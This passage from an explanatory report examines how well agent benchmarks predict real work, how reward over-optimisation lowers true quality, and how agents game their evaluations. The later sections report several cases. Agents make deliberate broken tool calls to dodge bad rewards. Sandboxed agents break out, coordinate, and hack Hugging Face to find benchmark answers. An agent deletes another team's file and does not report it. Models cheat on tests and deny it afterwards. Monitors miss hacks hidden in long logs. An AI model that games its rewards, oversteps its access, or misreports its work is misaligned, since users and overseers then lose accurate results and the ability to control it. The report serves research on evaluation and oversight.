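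For planning, a good public rank clearly carried over to some extent. For execution, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public scores give no indication of hidden performance. The leader's score fell from 72.73% in the public evaluation to 45.45% in the hidden one, while two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%.

Thirteen entries are too few to support that conclusion. The *p*-value of 0.71 means that, if the true correlation were zero, a result at least this far from zero would occur 71% of the time. Many other true correlations fit the data too. With 13 entries, an observed correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so the test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more often than not.

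The scores are also noisy because each scenario is worth nine points. An agent that passes 55% of such scenarios has a standard error of about 15 points on a set of 11. If the entries' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of ten points, only 100/(100 + 225), or 31%, of the variance in scores reflects real differences between entries. A true correlation of 0.5 would then shrink to about 0.15 in the observed scores, and a perfect correlation would shrink to 0.31. Luck shared by all the entries would reduce this shrinkage.

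There is better evidence that execution scores carried over less well than planning scores. If the true correlations were equal, an observed gap this wide would occur only about 1% of the time. But the 13 teams had only five distinct execution scores among them, and this coarse ranking may explain part of the gap.

The 11-point drop in average planning scores is also hard to interpret. The hidden scenarios may have been harder, or the teams may have specialised. The organisers also picked each team's best public result, with about seven finished attempts for every entry in the hidden test, so the winner's curse could account for much of the drop. But they chose the execution entries the same way, and those scores hardly fell.

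### Ranking by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose making this kind of check the basis of agent leaderboards. They define predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks used to score them and their ranks on other tasks, and they suggest three tests of increasing difficulty:

- Split the benchmark at random, rank the agents on one part and check the ranking on the other.
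- Rank them on all types of equipment except one, and check the ranking on the type left out. Repeat this for each type.
- Reword the tasks without changing what they ask for, for example by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details.

They then give each agent a score of

α × average result − β × instability of rank − γ × spread of results.

Instability is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across the three tests. Spread is the interquartile range of the agent's results on individual tasks, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They would choose the weights α, β and γ so that the ranking best predicts performance on new equipment and reworded tasks.

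They haven't yet tested the formula, and parts of it look doubtful. An agent whose rank improves on unfamiliar work loses as many points as one whose rank falls by the same amount. On pass/fail tasks, the spread is 0 for an agent with 76% success and 1 for an agent with 74%, so a tiny difference in reliability could cause a large change in ranking.

Checking whether rankings carry over is useful even without the formula, as long as the check allows for noise. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues say their concern would not apply if rankings carried over with a correlation of 0.85 or more in at least two of the three tests. But a benchmark with few tasks would fall short of 0.85 by chance alone. The random split shows how much chance lowers the correlation, because both parts contain the same kinds of task. If agents' ranks correlate at 0.8 across a random split and 0.5 across types of equipment,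 and the parts are of similar size, the true correlation between types is roughly 0.5/0.8, or 0.63.

All three tests use a single benchmark, however. They can show that a ranking holds when the equipment changes from chillers to pumps, but Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues have no data linking the ranking to outcomes in real factories, such as how often operators overrule the agent.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

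The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with real work of its own. Its Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied in November 2026. Epoch also gave both models tasks from its staff's jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

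Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round in October covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two models' predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, led with an average of 65% each. The scores are shares of the items on a grading rubric. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a 65% result still counts as a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person.

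None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, partly because Epoch had removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report could easily have recorded this as a success.

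Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. They point out that benchmarks often include only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Specialisation and an ordinary mismatch between benchmarks and other work could therefore both contribute to the gap, and Epoch's scores don't show how much each contributes.

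A single index can also hide differences among the tasks it does cover. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index at release, while Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Two models can tie on an index and differ widely at real work, even when the index is a good predictor overall. Suppose models' scores on real work have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.9 with the index. Among models with the same index score, real-work scores would still have a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 8.7 points. About one tied pair in six would differ by at least 17 points on real work. The index would reliably separate strong models from weak ones, but it would be little help in choosing between the top models.

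How models rank depends on the work, so Epoch's result also doesn't make Fable 5.2 the better choice for hard-to-check work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite a weak result in software engineering.

The company can therefore use scores on easily checked tasks to rule out weak agents, but it needs other evidence to choose among the strongest ones for work that is hard to check. Even if the scores predicted how well last year's agents did such work, they may be less predictive now, because developers can train directly on whatever a program can grade. It is more dependable to give the few best candidates a sample of the company's own open-ended work and pay experts to grade the results.

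## When does training on the record make real performance worse?

Suppose a vendor trains its agent directly on a recorded score, and the score rises from 80% to 95%. If the agent's true reliability rises from 80% to 85%, the score overstates the improvement, but the agent is still better than before. If its true reliability falls to 75%, the training has made the agent worse even though its score improved.

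Luck alone doesn't make real performance worse when quality and error are independent and roughly normal. Under the shrinkage formula, each extra point of score then adds *r* points to expected quality, and *r* is never negative. A constant error does no harm either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every piece of work still ranks all of it correctly. Training lowers true reliability only if the score favours behaviour that is worse than what it replaces.

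### A three-behaviour example

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example of how this can happen. A model responds to a request in one of three ways, which for a coding agent might be these:

| Behaviour | Share at the start | True quality | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful fix | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Quick fix | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
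| Patch written to match the tests | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

True quality is the chance that the work is acceptable, so its average is the agent's true reliability. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that is strongest in the test-matching patch. At the start, reward and true quality correlate at 0.88, so the reward looks like a good proxy.

Training multiplies each behaviour's share by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. This is the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. λ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

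| λ | Careful | Quick | Test-matching | Average reward | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The reward rises all the way down the table, while true reliability peaks at about 0.86, near λ = 0.035, and drops below its starting value once λ is less than about 0.008.

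Early in training, most of the gain comes from replacing quick fixes with careful ones, which improves both reward and quality. Once the quick fixes are nearly gone, the agent can raise its reward only by replacing careful fixes with test-matching patches. In general, as 1/λ increases, true reliability changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and quality in the agent's current behaviour. At λ = 0.02, their correlation is already about −0.8. The original correlation of 0.88 was accurate for a mix of work in which only 2% of the patches were test-matching.

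A small change in the reward can determine whether training improves or worsens real performance. If the test-matching patch earned 0.60 instead of 0.64, the same training would raise true reliability steadily towards 0.90. Wahi cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found four possible patterns under an imperfect proxy: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

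The same problem can occur without any training if an agent makes several attempts at a task and submits the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-*n* selection. In Gans's example, the agent's true reliability peaks at 0.84 with four attempts. With 19 or more, it is lower than with a single attempt, and with 100 it is 0.47.

### How Gao and colleagues measured the decline

The best-known experiment on this question is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied chatbot training, which commonly uses a reward model, a model that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and defined its "gold" score as the truth. The experiment worked like this:

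1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices.
3. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. To describe these curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the model's behaviour had moved from where it started. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when behaviour hasn't changed and is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* for best-of-*n* selection. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

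- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* selection
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

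The formulas also separate overstated gains from actual declines in performance. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score mostly to noise, which makes the gain look larger than it is. They attribute β, which produces the decline, mainly to extremal Goodhart effects. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

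Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons did less damage, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model five times larger gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

The experiment used the gold model in place of human judgement, so it left out the errors that people make when judging. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

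### What later experiments confirm and revise

Later work has found the same rise and fall under other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard for evaluating the results. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the results support the general shape of the curve more than the particular formula.

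*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar decline when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. After training on medical questions, a model's gold score on a separate health benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gold score averaged 28.2% from step 400 to step 600. In a science experiment, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4%. Because each peak is the highest of many scores, the winner's curse could explain some of the three-point medical decline, but it less plausibly explains the 17-point science decline. A record made up of the training questions would have looked excellent, because scores on them averaged 98.0% and 94.8% in the two experiments over the same steps.

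Pursuing a score can lower quality even without training. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), prompts that told data-science agents to maximise their reward raised the reward by at most 0.014 but lowered the quality of their work on hidden tests by 0.04 to 0.05.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* selection reached with up to 8,192 attempts. This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), which explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise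 it by only 40%.

The growth's exact form is less certain than its slowness. The square root of ln *M* fitted better than ln *M* for the larger proxies, but the two fitted about equally well for the smallest. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their formula with human judgements or by training a language model.

They also derive a limit on the true gain from optimisation:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

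Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising *K* above the logarithm has no further benefit, and doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 0.7.

In this theory, the gain levels off but never declines, because the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons. The declines in experiments therefore come from proxies that systematically misjudge some answers, as well as from limited data.

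### When extreme scores are mostly error

Frequent very large errors can also make further optimisation useless or harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

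Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares two types of error, both independent of quality and with variance 3. One is normal, and the other follows a heavy-tailed Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
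| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 probably means the work is unusually good and the error is also large. With heavy-tailed errors, the score is much more likely to come from a single enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, expected quality returns to the average as the required score increases. With independent but sufficiently light-tailed errors, expected quality grows without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit.

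They also prove that a KL penalty doesn't prevent the heavy-tailed failure. Suppose a trained agent behaves as before on 999 of every 1,000 tasks but exploits a scoring flaw worth 5,000 points on the other. Its average score rises by about five points. Even if the original agent would have exploited the flaw once in 100 billion tasks, the KL divergence between the two agents is only about 0.02.

This failure can't happen when rewards are bounded, as they are in a simple record of successes and failures. But true reliability still falls in Gans's example, where rewards are also bounded, because the errors in the reward depend on quality. The reward is 0.28 too low for the careful fix and 0.24 too high for the test-matching patch.

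Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence also explains Gao and colleagues' results. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This evidence is indirect because they measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors.

Errors that depend on quality can also do damage when they average out to zero at every level of quality. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, only work within one standard deviation of average quality has any error, so very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre work with large errors. As the score rises, expected quality tends to one standard deviation above average, the top of the mediocre range. Kwa and colleagues say it tends to zero, but their main point holds, because quality stops improving even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased.

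### When the agent runs out of free improvements

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why real performance declines. They represent each way an agent could behave as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward increases fastest. If the directions for the recorded and true rewards are less than 90° apart, training on the recorded reward raises both at first. When training reaches a face, it has to move along that face to keep raising the recorded reward, which may lower the true reward.

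In a two-dimensional version, an agent puts effort *x* into what the tests cover and *y* into everything else, with *x* + *y* at most 1. The recorded reward is 2*x* + *y*, but the true reward is *x* + 2*y*. Starting from zero effort, training increases *x* twice as fast as *y* until *x* = 2/3 and *y* = 1/3, where the recorded reward is 1.67 and the true reward is 1.33. The agent is now using all its effort, so training can raise the recorded reward further only by moving effort from *y* to *x*. At *x* = 1, the recorded reward has risen to 2 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

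Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. If a developer knows that the angle between the two directions is at most θ, training should stop once the recorded reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum possible rate. In the example, the angle is 37°, so the threshold is 60%. When the agent runs out of spare effort, the rate falls to 32% of the maximum, and the rule correctly stops training. But if the developer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would be 17%, and training would continue while the true reward fell.

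The rule therefore needs a reliable upper bound on how wrong the record could be. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive evaluation such as expert judgement, which for an agent would mean an audit.

They tested their account in small simulated environments, such as grids and decision trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. This percentage depends on the environments and rewards they chose, so it is little evidence of how often the problem occurs in commercial agents. With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every decline. But it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, and an agent trained without it would often have done better.

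### Is some reward hacking unavoidable?

Wang and Huang argue that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", because no evaluation covers every quality that matters. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. Let *w* be the importance of a quality to the user, *r* its weight in the evaluation, and *a* the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, between 0 and 1. The agent then behaves as if the quality had a weight of

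- *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w* if the evaluation measures it
- (1 − *a*)*w* if it doesn't.

Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest weight relative to their importance. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts no more effort into them than an ideal agent would, and usually less. They call this an equilibrium because it is the agent's best response to the evaluation, so it persists until the evaluation changes.

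Suppose test results and readability matter equally, the evaluation covers only test results, and *w* = *r* = 1 and *a* = 0.5. If each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on test results and 20% on readability. The total value is about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be ideal.

But this compares the trained agent with an ideal one, not with the agent before training. Suppose the untrained agent divided its effort evenly but wasted half of it. Its work would have been worth 1.00, compared with 1.34 after training and 1.41 for the ideal agent. Training leaves the user better off, even though readability falls by about 11%. If the untrained agent had wasted nothing, the same shift in effort would have made its work worse overall. Wang and Huang's theorem applies in both cases, so it can't show whether training did harm.

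The argument also needs a stronger assumption than limited evaluation. Wang and Huang's proof assumes that the unmeasured qualities have no weight in the evaluation, but a single number can reflect every quality. If the score in the example were test results plus readability, the agent would divide its effort evenly. Wahi notes that compressing a goal into one score doesn't by itself prove that hacking must occur. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the problem is also smaller when effort on a measured quality improves an unmeasured one, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and clarity.

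They also argue that giving agents more tools makes hacking more severe "without bound". Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that work together. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would cover 91% of the qualities for 10 tools, but only 10% for 100 tools.

Lower coverage can sometimes reduce the harm. In a version of the earlier example with many equally important qualities, where *r* is still 1 for each measured one, the loss compared with an ideal agent is 5.1% when the evaluation covers half of them, 5.7% when it covers a third and 3.5% when it covers a tenth. The loss falls at low coverage because the evaluation has less influence on how the agent divides its effort. If the evaluation's total weight stays the same but falls on fewer qualities, the loss keeps growing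 and reaches about 45% at one-tenth coverage. Reinforcement learning is probably closer to this second case, because it optimises whatever score it receives, however little that score covers.

Wang and Huang's result is therefore best read as explaining why agents neglect what nobody measures. Such neglect is a much broader category than reward hacking, if reward hacking means defeating a task's purpose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against reporting a single rate that combines this neglect with exploiting visible tests or tampering with the testing environment. Wang and Huang propose testing their theory by giving the same model more tools and checking whether the qualities left out of its evaluation get worse. A company could run a similar check by auditing an agent's work before and after training, including the qualities that its record leaves out.

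## What have agents done when their record was the goal?

The experiments on over-optimisation mostly used a model in place of human judges. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains on the reactions of its actual customers. Its coding model, Composer, learned mainly in simulated environments, but a simulation reproduces a computer much more faithfully than the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor now adds training on live use, in a repeating cycle:

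1. Collect billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from customers' sessions with the current version.
2. Convert the customers' reactions into rewards.
3. Train the model on these rewards with reinforcement learning.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests, and release it if it shows no significant decline.

A cycle takes about five hours, so customers can get several new versions in a day. The short cycle also lets the rewards come from sessions with the current version, which makes the training less likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

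Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two are also gains in proxies, which wouldn't reflect a fault that the customer hadn't noticed.

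### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a bad reward.

Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks and would succeed on 76 of the 80 easy ones and six of the 20 hard ones, for a success rate of 82%. If it makes a broken call on every hard task, those 20 disappear from the data and its recorded success rate rises to 95% (76 of 80), even though it has completed six fewer tasks.

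Jackson and colleagues write that Composer made broken calls deliberately, but training could have produced this behaviour without any plan by the agent. Training discouraged real attempts at hard tasks, which usually earned a bad reward, but did not discourage broken calls, so these became a growing share of the agent's behaviour. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in training and counting them as failures.

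The other failure was harder to fix because it exaggerated a useful behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a bad reward by asking the customer a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalise questions. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive never reversed, even though an agent that only asks questions gives up the rewards for good edits. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward function to stabilise it, though it doesn't say how.

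### Are users harder to fool than tests?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can exploit any part of the system, from how Cursor collects the data to how it calculates the reward. They say it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheat just looks like a higher score, but customers have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report.

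Cursor's failures only partly support this. In both, customers didn't get the edit they wanted, and they could hardly have missed that. Their annoyance didn't correct the model, because Cursor had discarded the data in one case and the reward didn't account for unwritten code in the other. Cursor's staff found the second problem by monitoring how often the agent made edits. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but the reward in these two cases did not capture what users wanted.

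In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The following week, OpenAI said that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update before its general release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the ratings and test results.

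A thumbs-up records how an answer strikes someone at the time. Whether an edit stays in the code depends partly on whether it works, so an agent can't earn Cursor's reward by flattery alone. But Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, before many bugs show up. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the customer will judge a finished result. The customer will also have much more work to check.

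### Breaking into another company to find the answers

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software, using a difficult benchmark called ExploitGym. To pass a task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without internet access. But many of them got online, shared what they found on an improvised message board and looked for answers in other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

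OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents trying to look up solutions were a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Most of the published explanation comes from OpenAI. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

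Tasks that seemed impossible played a large part in the incident. Before it, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches as they spent more effort on a task. A score that counts only correct answers does not reward an agent for stopping to say that it is stuck.

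The attack didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answer by cheating, but some had read the benchmark's public code, which also checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. They concluded that the answer alone would not be enough and kept going for days. OpenAI's internal grader didn't include that check, so anyone looking only at the scores would have seen no sign of the attack.

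Earlier training may have encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, had become more common as the run went on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward, so the training reinforced such behaviour.

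The incident is a poor guide to how often OpenAI's products would do this. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards to measure what it could do. In a later test built around ExploitGym, adding the instructions and surrounding software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Some agents also refused to take part after reading the message board.

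### How much cheating is in the scores?

Ordinary cheating on tests can account for much of a score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved searching for published solutions, reading answer files or similar shortcuts. Excluding those passes, the rate was 26.1%. This may understate what the models could do, because they might have been able to solve some of the same tasks honestly.

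Cheating raised some models' pass rates to up to five times the honest rate. If it had multiplied every model's rate by the same factor, about 1.6, the ranking would have stayed the same. Because the effect varied, choosing the highest score partly selects for cheating, just as choosing the top log partly selects for luck.

Earlier audits of such tasks had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one that found it in 0.3% of logs and another that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. These figures have different denominators, and the audits covered different models, so they don't measure a trend, but they show how much an estimate can depend on who does the audit and where they look.

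Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning, although each model appears to have attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so small increases could be chance. Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated may not help much. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

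The best current comparison across developers comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It includes a reward-hacking benchmark of ordinary tasks that an agent could complete by cheating. In one task, Faisal reports, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. This would have counted as a success in a log that recorded only the free space.

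Each model's result is the average share of runs in which it cheated, across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan and Faisal give these rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
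| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be luck, but the order near the top is less certain. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest measured rate of 20 models, so its true rate is probably a little higher (the winner's curse).

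The rates apply to tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat, so a company can't assume that 4.1% of its own work would involve cheating. Other tests give quite different figures. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 older models on multi-step tasks with tools, found rates between 0% and 13.9%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a shortcut and automatically detects whether the agent uses it. This avoids false positives but misses any other cheating, so its rates are lower bounds.

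Gray Swan sells evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It keeps its test items private, which makes them harder to train on but doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of an earlier version of the tracker's best model, warns that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability" in other settings.

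Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. Yet the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the lowest hacking rates on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. A model can cheat less often but more skilfully. However, skilful cheating is also harder to detect, so some of the improvement could be due to more cheating going unnoticed.

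*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports about agents from public posts. An automatic classifier labels 217 of them as reward hacking. Like METR's list of incidents, these complaints from ordinary users can't show how common the problem is outside tests.

### Spotting one bad command in a long log

A company could try having a second model read its agents' logs and remove the successes that came from cheating. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Meta, tested how well this works. They built a benchmark called HackBench from 169 logs of agents doing machine-learning research, such as training a model to reach the highest possible accuracy. Every log contains at least one hack, such as adding the test data to the training set or editing the grading program to keep only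 the agent's best result.

The median log has 264 commands and over a million characters, but only one command that belongs to a hack. The model reading each log has to list exactly which commands belong to hacks. Li and colleagues measure precision (the share of listed commands that really were hacks), recall (the share of hacking commands that the model listed) and F₁, which combines the two and is high only if both are. They calculate these scores for each log and average them across logs.

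| Model reading the logs | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

These are four of the eight models tested. Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands in an average log, and about 30% of the commands it listed as hacking were not.

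This is a stricter test than a company needs, because a model can notice that something is wrong without finding the exact command. The hacks are also mostly artificial. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions prohibited it, so Li and colleagues could collect only 41 logs with natural hacks. For the other 128, they had a model insert hacking commands into honest logs and adjust the later output to match. The surrounding reasoning came from an agent that wasn't cheating, so it wouldn't contain the remarks that often reveal a real cheat.

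In other respects the test is too easy. A model first screened the logs for natural hacks, so any it overlooked never entered the benchmark. And because every log contains a hack, the test can't measure how often a model would accuse an honest agent. Suppose a company's agent cheats on 4% of tasks, and a monitor flags 70% of those logs but also 5% of the honest ones. In a thousand tasks, it would flag 28 logs with cheating and 48 without. The other 12 cheating logs would stay in the record as successes.

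Detection works better on short, clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming problems where they could hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacks, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little. OpenAI found that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this doesn't show how well they would detect the next kind of cheating.

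### When other agents read the record

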